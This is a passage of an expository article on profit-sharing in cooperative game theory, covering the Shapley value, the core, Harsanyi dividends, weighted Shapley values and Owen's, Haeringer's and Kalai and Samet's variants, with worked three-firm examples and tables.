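# Weighted and capability-adjusted Shapley values in profit sharing

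## Dividing a joint profit: the Shapley value and the core

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint profit among the people or firms who earned it, according to what each contributed. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953. It belongs to cooperative game theory, which uses what groups of players can achieve to determine what each player should receive. Players who contribute equally receive equal amounts. A weighted Shapley value relaxes that requirement so that the division can also reflect outside facts about the players, such as their size or bargaining ability. In some applied work, much of it on business alliances, researchers calculate the ordinary Shapley value and then adjust the payoffs using scores for capability, effort or risk.

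### Games and worths

A game consists of a set of players and a number v(S) for every coalition S, which can be any group from one player to all of them. This number, the coalition's worth, is the profit it can secure without the other players. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, named two assumptions behind the use of a single number. First, the players have money, or something like it, that they can pass freely among themselves. Second, outsiders who threaten a coalition can do so at negligible cost to themselves. Otherwise v(S) is too low, because it allows for threats that nobody would want to carry out. Firms that divide a cash profit easily meet the first assumption. The second may fail when one partner could ruin another only by ruining itself.

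Three hypothetical firms, A, B and C, are considering a joint venture. Alone, A would earn 40, and B and C would earn 10 each. A and B together would earn 62, as would A and C. B and C together would earn 20, the same as they would earn separately. All three together would earn 90.

Splitting the 90 equally would give each firm 30, which is less than the 40 A can earn alone. Another rule pays each firm its stand-alone worth and splits the remaining 30 equally, giving A 50 and B and C 20 each. No firm loses by joining under this rule, but Dehez and Pacini (2024), in *A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core*, observe that it takes no account of differences in the players' contributions. A adds more than its stand-alone 40 to the profit of every coalition it joins, while B and C gain nothing by cooperating without A. These differences are reflected in the worths of the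 pairs, which the rule does not use.

### Splitting the dividends

Dividends take the pairs into account. The economist John Harsanyi introduced them in 1959, and Dehez (2015) organizes his survey of the field, *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, around them. The dividend of a coalition is the part of its worth that the smaller coalitions within it do not produce. A single player's dividend is its stand-alone worth. For A and B the dividend is 62 − 40 − 10 = 12, and for A and C it is also 12. For B and C it is 20 − 10 − 10 = 0. The dividend of all three firms is 90 minus the dividends of all the smaller coalitions, or 90 − 40 − 10 − 10 − 12 − 12 − 0 = 6.

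The Shapley value splits every coalition's dividend equally among its members. If d(S) is the dividend of coalition S and |S| is the number of its members, player i receives the sum of d(S)/|S| over all coalitions S that contain i. In the three-firm venture, A receives 54, and B and C receive 18 each.

| Coalition | Worth | Dividend | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
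| A | 40 | 40 | 40 | – | – |
| B | 10 | 10 | – | 10 | – |
| C | 10 | 10 | – | – | 10 |
| A, B | 62 | 12 | 6 | 6 | – |
| A, C | 62 | 12 | 6 | – | 6 |
| B, C | 20 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 90 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Payoff | | 90 | 54 | 18 | 18 |

Compared with an equal split of the surplus, A gains 4 and the other two lose 2 each. A gains because it belongs to both pairs in the table that produce something extra.

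A dividend can also be negative. Shapley's paper of 1967 describes a market in which each player owns either one right glove or one left glove. A pair sells for a dollar and an odd glove is worthless. Suppose two players own right gloves and one owns a left glove. The left-glove owner can make a dollar with either of the others, so each of those two pairs has a dividend of 1. All three together can still assemble only one pair of gloves, so their worth is 1 and their dividend is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. This negative dividend corrects for counting the dollar twice, since the two pairs of players cannot both earn it. Splitting each dividend equally among its members gives the left-glove owner 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3 of a dollar and each right-glove owner 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Negative dividends become important once players have weights, because a player with a larger share of a negative dividend loses more.

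### Averaging over arrival orders

A second procedure leads to the same payoffs. In the lecture notes *Classical Cooperative Theory II*, Hart pictures the players entering a room one by one in a random order, with every order equally likely. Each player receives the amount by which their arrival raises the worth of the group in the room. The Shapley value is the average of these amounts over all orders. Three firms can arrive in six orders.

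| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40 | 22 | 28 |
| A, C, B | 40 | 28 | 22 |
| B, A, C | 52 | 10 | 28 |
| B, C, A | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 52 | 28 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| Average | 54 | 18 | 18 |

The two procedures agree because the last member of a coalition to arrive adds that coalition's dividend. In the order A, B, C, B adds its own 10 and the 12 that A and B earn as a pair. C then adds its own 10, the 12 it earns with A, the zero it earns with B, and the 6 that requires all three. When all orders are equally likely, each member of a coalition is equally likely to arrive last, so on average the members split the dividend equally.

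For larger games, it is quicker to group the orders by the coalition that a player completes. In a game with n players, the chance that a given player completes a particular coalition of s members is (s − 1)!(n − s)!/n!. With three players, the chance is 1/3 for arriving first, 1/6 for completing each of the two possible pairs and 1/3 for arriving last. A's payoff is then 40/3 + 52/6 + 52/6 + 70/3, which is again 54. The firms need not have actually joined in any order. Giving every order the same chance treats the firms alike before their contributions are considered.

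### The four conditions

Shapley started from conditions that a fair division should meet, rather than from either procedure, and proved that only one rule meets them all. Today's usual version has four conditions.

- Efficiency: the payoffs add up to exactly the worth of the coalition of all players.
- Symmetry: players who contribute the same to every coalition receive the same payoff.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.
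- Additivity: if the same players take part in two games, their payoffs in the combined game are the sums of their payoffs in the separate games.

Efficiency here means only that the players distribute the whole profit, whether or not they could have organised the work better.

A short proof shows that only one rule satisfies these conditions. It starts with unanimity games, in which one unit of profit arises only if every member of a given coalition takes part. Players outside the coalition add nothing, so the null-player condition gives them nothing. The members are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares, and efficiency makes those shares add up to one. If the coalition has four members, for example, each receives a quarter. The same argument holds if the prize is 12 or −1 instead of one. Any game is a sum of unanimity games, one for each coalition, with the coalition's dividend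 as the prize. By additivity, we can solve these games separately and add the results, so the only possible rule splits each coalition's dividend equally among its members.

This argument uses symmetry only to divide the prize among the members of a coalition. Without it, the other three conditions would still keep each dividend inside its own coalition in a unanimity game, but they would not determine each member's share, and weighted division starts from this problem. Symmetry also requires a profit that players can divide finely. In *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value*, Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues (2025) study prizes such as parliamentary seats and have to give up symmetry, because two players who jointly win one seat cannot each receive half of it.

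Additivity is the hardest of the conditions to defend as a principle of fairness. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, regards it as a mathematical property that keeps the solution simple to compute. But H. Peyton Young showed in 1985 that the Shapley value can be derived without it. Young kept efficiency and symmetry and replaced additivity and the null-player condition with the requirement that a player's payoff depend only on that player's own contributions to coalitions. The Shapley value is the only solution that satisfies these three conditions.

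### The core

A division can be fair by these standards and still give some players a reason to leave. The core is the set of efficient divisions under which no coalition receives less than its own worth. If a division lies outside the core, some coalition could leave, earn its worth on its own and pay each member more. Serrano traces the idea to the economist Francis Edgeworth in 1881, and Donald Gillies brought it into game theory in the 1950s.

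For the three-firm venture, write a, b and c for the payoffs of A, B and C. The core consists of all divisions that satisfy

a + b + c = 90,
a ≥ 40, b ≥ 10, c ≥ 10,
a + b ≥ 62, a + c ≥ 62, b + c ≥ 20.

Since the payoffs add up to 90, the minimum for any pair sets the maximum for the third firm. A and B must receive at least 62 together, so C can receive at most 28. By the same reasoning, B can receive at most 28 and A at most 70. The Shapley payoffs of 54, 18 and 18 are well within these limits, since A and B together receive 72 against a worth of 62, and B and C together receive 36 against a worth of 20. Many other divisions are also within the limits, and A could receive anything from 40 to 70 without giving any group a reason to leave, so stability alone does not determine the division.

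In other games the core is empty. Serrano's example has three players, any two of whom can secure a profit of 1, while all three together also earn 1. A division in the core would have to give each pair at least 1. Adding these three requirements counts each player twice, so the payoffs would have to total at least 1.5, but only 1 is available. Under any division, two players can therefore do better by dropping the third. According to Dehez, a three-player game in which coalitions never lose by merging has a nonempty core exactly when the worths of the three pairs add up to no more than twice the worth of all three players together. In the venture the pairs add up to 144, which is below the limit of 180, so the core is not empty.

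The Shapley value can lie outside the core even when the core is not empty. In any core division of the glove market, the left-glove owner and either right-glove owner must together receive the whole dollar, which leaves nothing for the other right-glove owner. The only division in the core therefore gives the left-glove owner everything, whereas the Shapley value pays each right-glove owner a sixth of a dollar. Shapley defended the difference as some credit for the bargaining power of the side with too many gloves, which might collude to hold back its supply. The core gives no such credit because each right-glove owner can undercut the other.

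Dehez and Pacini work through a case closer to a business venture. Three players earn 25, 15 and 20 alone. The first and second earn 40 together, the first and third 69, and the second and third 66, while the total profit of all three varies. The core is no longer empty once the total reaches 91. At that total the Shapley value pays 29, 22.5 and 39.5, so the second and third players together receive 62 when they could earn 66 by leaving. They receive 66 only when the total reaches 97. Dehez and Pacini also calculated that the Shapley value belongs to the core in 64 per cent of three-player games in which merging never loses money and the core is not empty. They assumed that, after rescaling, all admissible worths of the pairs are equally likely, so the figure measures how demanding the condition is and is only weak evidence of how often real ventures meet it.

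The problem never arises in convex games, in which a player's contribution never falls as the coalition it joins grows. Shapley proved in 1971 that a convex game always has a core and that the Shapley value belongs to it. The three-firm venture is convex. A adds 40 on its own, 52 to either of the other firms and 70 to both. B adds 10 on its own, 10 to C, 22 to A and 28 to A and C together, and the figures for C are the same with B and C exchanged. A quicker check is that the venture has no negative dividends, which is enough to make any game convex.

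Convexity is enough because, in a convex game, the payoffs from each arrival order form a division in the core, and any average of divisions in the core is also in the core. The divisions from the single orders are the core's corner points. In the venture, the order A, B, C gives 40, 22 and 28, so A gets only its stand-alone worth, while the orders in which A comes last give it the maximum of 70. The average stays in the core even when some orders count for more than others, so convexity also matters for weighted divisions. But convexity is a strong requirement. Only 30 per cent of the games in Dehez and Pacini's calculation satisfy it, and their own example does so only when the total is at least 115.

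### What the worths leave out

All of these calculations use the worths and no other fact about the players. Serrano, for example, describes a parliament in which two large parties hold 46 seats each, a middling party holds 5 and three small parties hold one each. A bill needs 51 votes, so any two of the three largest parties can pass it, and the small parties never make a difference. The Shapley value therefore gives a third each to the two large parties and the party with 5 seats. This is a defensible, even illuminating, measure of power over legislation, but voters of the large parties might find it an odd way to share out ministries or party funding.

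The division also depends on who counts as one player. *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari, 2018) considers the game in which any two of three players can secure the whole profit. Treated separately, the players receive a third each. If two of them merge into one player, the merged player receives everything, whereas the two received only two thirds between them when separate. Equal treatment applies to the units listed as players, and a firm with a thousand employees and a firm with ten may each be listed as one player.

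In the three-firm venture, B and C are interchangeable in the worths, so each receives 18. If C's engineers made its partnership with A more profitable than B's, the worths would already reflect that difference, because v(AC) would exceed v(AB). But C might also bring a skill, a risk or a workforce that the worths do not reflect. In Dehez's account, Shapley's weights are meant to cover such "asymmetries that are not included in the underlying game".

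## Shapley's weights and Owen's finding that more weight can mean less pay, 1953 to 2006

Shapley proposed both the symmetric value and weights in 1953. In his Princeton doctoral thesis, *Additive and Non-Additive Set Functions*, he wrote that symmetry can be inappropriate because of "differences in the external characteristics of the players" (quoted in Haeringer, 1998, *A New Weight Scheme for the Shapley Value*). He gave bargaining ability as an example.

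Suppose two players earn nothing alone and one unit of profit together. The Shapley value gives each half. But as Kalai and Samet (1987) point out in *On Weighted Shapley Values*, the project may demand more effort from one player than from the other, or one player may represent a large group of people and the other a small one. The coalitions' worths don't reflect either difference, since neither player can earn anything alone, however hard it works or however many people it represents.

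### Splitting dividends by weight

Shapley gave each player i a positive weight w_i. The members of a coalition then split its dividend in proportion to their weights. If w(S) is the sum of the weights of the members of S and d(S) is the dividend of S, player i receives the sum of

(w_i / w(S)) × d(S)

over all coalitions S that contain i. Equal weights give the Shapley value again. Only the ratios between weights matter, so weights of 2, 2 and 6 lead to the same payoffs as weights of 1, 1 and 3.

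In the three-firm venture, suppose the partners agree to give C three times the weight of A or B. C then takes three quarters of the dividend it produces with A, and three fifths of the dividend that requires all three firms.

| Coalition | Dividend | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | – | – |
| B | 10 | – | 10 | – |
| C | 10 | – | – | 10 |
| A, B | 12 | 6 | 6 | – |
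| A, C | 12 | 3 | – | 9 |
| B, C | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Payoff | 90 | 50.2 | 17.2 | 22.6 |

C receives 4.6 more than under equal weights, 3.8 of it from A and 0.8 from B. B and C still contribute the same amounts to every coalition, so the new division violates symmetry, as intended. Shapley's other three conditions still hold because the shares of each dividend add up to the whole dividend, a null player belongs to no coalition with a nonzero dividend, and the dividends of two games add up when the games are combined.

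The weights do not affect the 60 that the firms would earn separately, because a single firm's dividend has only one claimant. Beyond what it would earn alone, C can receive a share only of the 12 it produces with A and the 6 that requires all three. Its payoff therefore stays between 10 and 28, whatever its weight. The upper limit is what C adds when it joins A and B.

Dropping symmetry would also allow C to take three times as much as A from the dividend they produce as a pair, but only half as much as A from the dividend that requires all three firms. Shapley's formula rules this out by keeping the ratio between two players' shares the same in every coalition that includes both. The weights must be positive because shares would be undefined in a coalition whose members all had zero weight. Kalai and Samet later filled this gap.

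### Late arrivals

The weighted value is also an average over arrival orders, but some orders count more than others. Kalai and Samet build each order from the end. They pick the last player at random, with each player's chance proportional to its weight. They pick the next-to-last player the same way from those who remain, and continue until every player has a place.

The venture's weights add up to 5, so C has a 3/5 chance of arriving last. A and B are then equally likely to take the middle place, so the order A, B, C has a chance of 3/5 × 1/2 = 6/20. A has a 1/5 chance of arriving last, which leaves B and C with weights of 1 and 3. C then has a 3/4 chance of taking the middle place, so the order B, C, A has a chance of 1/5 × 3/4 = 3/20.

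| Order of arrival | Chance with equal weights | Chance with weights 1:1:3 | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1/6 | 6/20 | 28 |
| B, A, C | 1/6 | 6/20 | 28 |
| A, C, B | 1/6 | 3/20 | 22 |
| B, C, A | 1/6 | 3/20 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 1/6 | 1/20 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 1/6 | 1/20 | 10 |

Weighting C's contributions by the chances in the third column gives 22.6, the same payoff as before.

The two procedures agree because the last member of a coalition S to arrive adds the coalition's dividend, and each member i has a w_i/w(S) chance of being last. Kalai and Samet prove this by working backwards through the order until they reach a member of the coalition, who must be the last of its members to arrive. Outsiders may fill some of the later places, but they do not affect the ratio between the members' chances at that draw. For example, C arrives after A in the first three orders of the table, which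 have a combined chance of 15/20, and this matches C's three-quarter share of their joint dividend.

The payoffs would differ if the draw started from the front instead of the end, using the inverse of each weight to make light players more likely to come early. C would still tend to arrive late, but its chance of being last would be 9/14 instead of 3/5.

Dehez describes a mechanical version of the draw for whole-number weights. Each player has as many tokens as its weight. The tokens come out one at a time, and a player arrives when its last token comes out. If players 1, 2 and 3 have weights of 1, 2 and 3, there are 60 possible sequences of tokens. The sequence 3, 2, 3, 3, 1, 2 produces the arrival order 3, 1, 2, because player 3's last token comes out fourth, player 1's only token fifth and player 2's last token sixth.

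The tokens could stand for signatures. Suppose A and B each need one manager's signature to join the venture, while C needs three managers to sign. Each manager signs at a random moment between time 0 and time 1, independently of the others. The chance that A has joined by time t is t. C joins only once all three of its managers have signed, so its chance is t × t × t. At time 1/2, the chance is 1/2 for A and 1/8 for C.

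The game theorist Guillermo Owen found a formula that works this way for any positive weights, including fractions. In *Multilinear Extensions of Games* (1972), Owen extended a game to a function of the players' probabilities of taking part. As Kalai and Samet explain, this function gives the expected worth of the coalition that forms when each player joins independently with its own probability. If each player i joins by time t with probability t^w_i, then a player's weighted value is the average of what it adds when it joins.

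For C, the calculation takes one line. If C arrives at time t, it adds its own 10, another 12 if A is present, and a further 6 if both A and B are present. On average this comes to 10 + 12t + 6t². Since C has joined by time t with probability t³, its arrival time has the density 3t², and its payoff is

∫₀¹ (10 + 12t + 6t²) × 3t² dt = 10 + 9 + 3.6 = 22.6.

The three terms are C's shares of its three nonzero dividends.

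### Owen's game

In the venture, a firm earns more by arriving late because each firm adds more to a larger group. In other games, a player adds less to a larger group, so a heavy weight reduces the player's earnings. Owen had made this point four years earlier, in *A Note on the Shapley Value*. Haeringer credits him with the result and illustrates it with a three-player game. Each player earns nothing alone. Players 1 and 2 earn 12 together, and either of them can earn 6 with player 3. All three together earn 12, so player 3 is useful to player 1 or 2 when the other is absent but adds nothing once both have joined.

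The dividends of the three pairs are 12, 6 and 6, which add up to 24. The three players together can earn only 12, so the dividend of all three is 12 − 24 = −12. With equal weights, player 3 receives 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 and the other two receive 5 each. If player 3 instead has a weight of 3 and the others have a weight of 1, player 3 takes three quarters of the dividend of each of its pairs and three fifths of the −12. Its payoff falls to 4.5 + 4.5 − 7.2 = 1.8, while the payoffs of players 1 and 2 rise to 5.1 each.

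A formula gives player 3's payoff for any weight t when the other two players have a weight of 1. Player 3 takes the fraction t/(1 + t) of two dividends of 6, and the fraction t/(2 + t) of the −12. Its payoff is

12t/(1 + t) − 12t/(2 + t) = 12t / ((1 + t)(2 + t)).

Dividing the top and bottom by t turns this into 12/(t + 3 + 2/t). Player 3's payoff is highest where t + 2/t is smallest, at t = √2 (about 1.41), and is about 2.06 there. As t increases further, the payoff falls towards zero.

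| Weight of player 3 | From its two pairs | Share of the −12 | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.00 | −2.40 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 6.00 | −4.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.41 | 7.03 | −4.97 | 2.06 |
| 2 | 8.00 | −6.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 9.00 | −7.20 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.91 | −10.00 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 11.88 | −11.76 | 0.12 |

Doubling player 3's weight from 1 to 2 has no effect on its payoff. If partners gave it a weight of 10 to reward exceptional effort, they would cut its payoff by more than half. Extra weight can also reduce the payoff of a stronger player. With the other weights held at 1, player 1's payoff peaks at about 6.43 when its weight is roughly 5.5, then declines towards 6 as that weight rises further.

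A player with more weight takes a larger share of every dividend, whether positive or negative. Ertemel (2026), in *Recovering Weighted Shapley Values from Position Preferences*, interprets this as a lottery within each coalition, where each member's chance of being drawn is proportional to its weight. The member drawn receives the whole dividend if it is positive and pays it if it is negative. A player's payoff is its expected total from all the lotteries.

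In this game, player 3 takes part in two lotteries, each with a prize of 6, and a third that decides who pays a bill of 12. Raising its weight from 1 to 3 increases its chance of winning each prize from 1/2 to 3/4, which adds 3 to its winnings on average. It also increases its chance of paying the bill from 1/3 to 3/5, which costs it 3.2 on average. The bill has three possible payers while each prize has only two possible winners, so player 3's chance of paying starts lower and has further to rise. With an extremely large weight, player 3 would almost certainly win both prizes and pay the whole bill.

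The arrival orders give another explanation. Player 3 adds nothing if it arrives first, 6 if it arrives second, and nothing if it arrives last, because by then players 1 and 2 have already made their 12. Its income therefore depends on how often it arrives second. With equal weights, that happens a third of the time. With a weight of 3, player 3 arrives last 60 per cent of the time and second only 30 per cent, so it receives 30 per cent of 6, or 1.8. A small extra weight helps player 3 by making it less likely to arrive first, but a larger one makes it arrive last too often.

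Shapley's glove market, with one left glove and two right gloves, behaves in the same way. If one right-glove owner has a weight of t and the other two players have a weight of 1, that owner receives t/(1 + t) − t/(2 + t) of a dollar, which is one twelfth of player 3's payoff in Owen's game. The owner receives about 17 cents when t is 1, but 15 cents when t is 3. Shapley introduced weights to represent bargaining ability, yet in his glove market a right-glove owner with more bargaining ability can earn less.

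### What a weight measures

Owen suggested thinking of weights as "coefficients of slowness to reach decision". The signatures fit this description well, since a firm that needs more of them will usually commit later. Whether the delay is profitable depends on the game. In the venture, the last firm to join collects the gains that require everyone, but in Owen's game, if player 3 is slow, its potential partners no longer need it by the time it joins.

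Bargaining ability should help the player who has it. If a player's payoff can fall when only its weight rises, the weight cannot measure that ability in every game. This objection does not apply to games without negative dividends, because a player with more weight gets a larger share of every dividend it splits with others. More generally, it does not apply to convex games, which Monderer, Samet and Shapley identified in 1992 as exactly the games in which payoffs never fall with weight. The venture has no negative dividends, so its partners could safely use weights to reward C for skill or effort.

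Patience is a more difficult case. Long after Owen's note, Kalai and Samet listed it with bargaining ability and past experience among the factors that could determine the weights. A patient negotiator may well commit late, and in ordinary bargaining this patience helps because the negotiator can refuse a poor offer and wait for a better one. In the weighted value, a player who arrives late does not negotiate and receives only what it adds to the players already present. That amount can be large or small, and waiting does not increase it.

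Interpreting weights as power has nevertheless remained common. Ertemel lists bargaining strength as one possible meaning, along with entitlement and institutional standing. Radzik (2012), in *A new look at the role of players' weights*, gives further examples in which the weighted value changes with the weights in surprising ways. The interpretation is sound for some games and wrong for others, so using weights as rewards requires checking the game first. Listing the game's dividends is often enough, because Owen's result cannot occur in a game without negative dividends.

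### Haeringer's inverted weights

Haeringer kept the interpretation but changed the rule. He argues that each member of a coalition tries to get as much as possible of a positive dividend and to pay as little as possible of a negative one. A strong bargainer should therefore get a large share of the gains and a small share of the losses, so his rule uses the weights w_i for positive dividends and their inverses, 1/w_i, for negative ones.

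More weight now helps a player in any game, because it increases the player's share of each positive dividend and reduces its share of each negative one. If a game has no negative dividends, Haeringer's payoffs are the same as Shapley's, so the venture with weights of 1:1:3 still pays 50.2, 17.2 and 22.6.

In Owen's game the results are very different. Haeringer gives the players weights of 1, 2 and 3. They share the −12 in proportion to the inverses of those weights, 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so they bear 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 of it.

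| Coalition | Dividend | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 12 | 4.00 | 8.00 | – |
| 1, 3 | 6 | 1.50 | – | 4.50 |
| 2, 3 | 6 | – | 2.40 | 3.60 |
| 1, 2, 3 | −12 | −6.55 | −3.27 | −2.18 |
| Payoff | 12 | −1.05 | 7.13 | 5.92 |

Player 1 would have to pay 1.05 to take part, although it could stay out and keep its stand-alone worth of zero. With the same weights, Shapley's weighted value would give the players 3.5, 6.4 and 2.1. No player in this game can receive less than zero under Shapley's rule, because the rule averages what a player adds in different arrival orders, and no player reduces a group's worth by joining it. Haeringer acknowledges that his own rule can produce negative payoffs.

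The rule can also pay a player more than it ever contributes. Return to equal weights of 1 for players 1 and 2 and a weight of t for player 3. Under Haeringer's rule, player 3 receives

12t/(1 + t) − 12/(1 + 2t).

With t = 3 this is about 7.29, although player 3 never adds more than 6 to any coalition. As its weight grows, its payoff approaches the full 12 that players 1 and 2 could have earned without it. The payoff approaches −12 as the weight shrinks and is already negative below a weight of about 0.71, so a player rated 30 per cent below its partners would owe them money.

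These extremes result from treating a negative dividend as a loss that the players must bear. Nobody loses money in Owen's game. The −12 corrects for the dividends of the three pairs, which count the same 12 units of profit twice. A player that avoids its share of that correction keeps a gain the group never made, and another player has to cover the difference. Haeringer's argument is more convincing when a negative dividend reflects a real loss from working together, such as duplicated offices or a clash between two sales teams.

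Haeringer's rule is also only partly additive. Suppose two firms, with weights of 1 and 3, share two projects. The first project earns 12 if they cooperate and nothing otherwise. In the second, each firm would earn 10 alone, but a contract obliges them to work together and they earn only 8 in total. The dividends of the pair are 12 and −12. If the firms combine the projects before dividing the profit, the dividends cancel and each firm receives 10 under either rule. If they settle the projects separately, Shapley's weights still give each firm a total of 10, but Haeringer's rule gives the lighter firm 3 from the first project and 1 from the second, and the heavier firm 9 and 7, for totals of 4 and 16.

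Haeringer accepts this consequence. In his view, adding such games together hides the conflict between the players in one of them. In his 1998 working paper, he therefore requires additivity only when every coalition's dividend has the same sign in both games, or is zero in one of them. He also requires efficiency, the null-player condition and two conditions on the weights. The first is that interchangeable players receive payoffs in proportion to their weights. The second, which he calls power inversion, is that the ratio between two members' payoffs in a unanimity game reverses when the prize becomes a loss. As worded, the proportionality condition also covers games made up entirely of losses, where it would contradict power inversion unless the weights were equal. The proof needs proportionality only for gains, and with that restriction Haeringer's rule is the only one that satisfies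 all five conditions.

A second set of conditions in the same paper does not take weights as given, but requires that interchangeable players split their joint payoff in the same ratio in all games of gains, and likewise in all games of losses. Haeringer's 1999 version of the paper also has two characterizations. Haeringer published the scheme in *A new weight scheme for the Shapley value* (Haeringer, 2006). Dehez's description of the published rule matches the working paper's, in that a heavier player gets a larger share of positive dividends and a smaller share of negative ones.

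## Kalai and Samet's weight systems, 1981 to 1987

Ehud Kalai and Dov Samet kept Shapley's formula and looked for the principles that lead to it, whereas Haeringer later changed the formula because of its effect on negative dividends. They also allowed some players to have zero weight, which Shapley had ruled out by requiring positive weights. They circulated their results as a discussion paper in 1983 and published them in 1987.

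### Two players with zero weight

A single weight of zero causes no difficulty. If C has a weight of zero in the three-firm venture and the other two firms have a weight of 1, C receives its stand-alone worth of 10 but no share of the 12 it produces with A or the 6 that requires all three firms.

If A and C have a weight of zero and B has a weight of 1, B takes the whole dividend of every coalition it belongs to. But A and C also produce 12 without B, and the formula gives each a share of 0/0.

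If very small weights replace the zeros, the result depends on how fast those weights shrink relative to one another, as Dehez explains. If A and C both have a weight of 0.001, they split the 12 equally. If C's weight is 0.003 instead, C takes three quarters, even when both weights shrink a thousandfold. If C's weight is always the square of A's, C's share approaches zero as the weights shrink. B's payoff approaches 28 in all three cases, while C's approaches 16, 19 and 10 respectively. Dehez considers it natural to treat players with zero weight equally when nothing else distinguishes them, which would give A and C 6 each.

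### Priority classes

Kalai and Samet add the missing information to the weights. In their weight system, every player has a positive weight and belongs to one of several ranked classes. A coalition's dividend is shared only among its members from the highest class present, in proportion to their weights. A player in a lower class therefore has zero weight relative to a player in a higher class, but a definite weight relative to others in its own class.

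In Ertemel's four-player example, players 1 and 2 form the higher class, with weights in the ratio 2:1, and players 3 and 4 form the lower class, with weights in the ratio 3:1. In a unanimity game, one unit of profit is divided as follows.

| Players needed for the unit | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | – |
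| 2 and 3 | – | 1 | 0 | – |
| 3 and 4 | – | – | 3/4 | 1/4 |

Player 3 is indispensable in every row but receives a share only in the last, where no member of the higher class takes part. Weights in different classes are not comparable, so multiplying the weights of players 3 and 4 by a hundred would not change any player's share.

Ertemel then combines four dividends: 4 for players 1 and 2, 8 for players 3 and 4, −2 for players 1, 2 and 3, and 3 for players 1 and 4. Player 1 receives 8/3 − 4/3 + 3 = 13/3, and player 2 receives 4/3 − 2/3 = 2/3. Players 3 and 4 receive 6 and 2. Priority decides who shares a dividend, so players 1 and 2, who form the higher class, bear all of the negative one. Priority does not guarantee a large payoff, since player 2 receives much less than player 3.

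Owen's game is a sharper example. If player 3 has priority over the other two, it takes both dividends of 6 and the whole −12, which sum to zero. If it ranks below them, it gets no share of any dividend and again receives nothing. Players 1 and 2, with equal weights, receive 6 each in both cases.

Every member of a lower class arrives before any member of a higher class. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two players in the lower class and three in the higher. The order is drawn from the end, so only the three higher-class players compete for the last three places. The two lower-class players then compete for second place, and the loser goes first. The paper also extends the method to rankings that leave some pairs of players unranked, which classes cannot represent.

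Owen's formula is just as easy to adapt. With two classes, the lower class arrives in the first half of the available time and the higher class in the second.

Kalai and Samet prove that positive weights can approximate any weight system as closely as desired. In Ertemel's example, weights of 2, 1, 0.03 and 0.01 leave player 3 with about 1 per cent of the dividend it shares with players 1 and 2. The classes thus add only limiting cases, some of them important. If every firm in the venture has its own class, with A lowest and C highest, the only possible arrival order is A, B, C, and the payoffs are 40, 22 and 28. Positive weights can approach this division, which is a corner of the core, but never reach it. Monderer, Samet and Shapley later proved that every division in the core of any game is a weighted value, provided these limiting cases are included.

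### The five axioms

Kalai and Samet's characterization uses five conditions. Three are Shapley's: efficiency, additivity and the null-player condition, which Kalai and Samet call the dummy-player axiom. The other two replace symmetry.

- Positivity: if no coalition's worth ever falls when another player joins, no player receives a negative payoff.
- Partnership: the members of a partnership divide their joint payoff as they would divide a prize of that size in a unanimity game among themselves.

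A partnership is a group whose members add nothing to any outside coalition unless all of them join. For example, suppose a manufacturer, M, can earn 20 alone. Two inventors, P and Q, own patents that are useless separately but would together earn 12 in licence fees. Together, all three would earn 50. M earns no more with one inventor than with none, so P and Q are partners.

The dividends are 20 for M alone, 12 for the two inventors and 50 − 20 − 12 = 18 for all three. Let the weights of M, P and Q be 3, 2 and 1.

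| Coalition | Dividend | Share of M | Share of P | Share of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 20 | 20 | – | – |
| P, Q | 12 | – | 8 | 4 |
| M, P, Q | 18 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Payoff | 50 | 29 | 14 | 7 |

The inventors receive 21 between them. If they divided a prize of 21 that required both of them and nobody else, their weights would again give P 14 and Q 7. The partnership axiom requires the two divisions to match.

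A different rule could give P two thirds of the 12 but split the inventors' half of the 18 equally. P would then receive 12.5 and Q 8.5. Their joint payoff would still be 21, but if they divided that sum between themselves, P would get 14 and Q 7. P would therefore prefer to divide the money in two stages, and Q in one.

Kalai and Samet argue that a partnership behaves like one individual, since its parts are powerless. Its members can therefore take a joint share and bargain over it afterwards. The argument is persuasive if the inventors negotiate with M as a unit. It is weaker if M can influence how they divide the money, perhaps by promising one of them future work.

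The axiom keeps the ratio between two players' shares the same in every coalition. Ertemel proves that, given conditions parallel to the other four, it is equivalent to a rule about removing players from a unanimity game. If three players share a unit as 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the first two must share a unit that requires only them as 3/5 and 2/5, which preserves their ratio of 3:2. Priority classes enter the theory through cases such as 0, 0 and 1, where the first two players have no ratio to preserve and may divide their own unit in any way, including giving all of it to one of them.

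Without positivity, some weights could be negative. Ertemel considers three players with "weights" of 4, −1 and −2, which add up to 1. In a unanimity game among all three, the first player would receive 4 units, while the others would have to pay 1 and 2 units to help produce the prize. The ratios stay the same in every coalition and the payoffs add up correctly, so only positivity rules this out.

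Neither positivity nor partnership is a weaker form of equal treatment, so Casajus (2019), in *Relaxations of symmetry and the weighted Shapley values*, replaces both with conditions derived from symmetry.

### Why only weighted values satisfy the axioms

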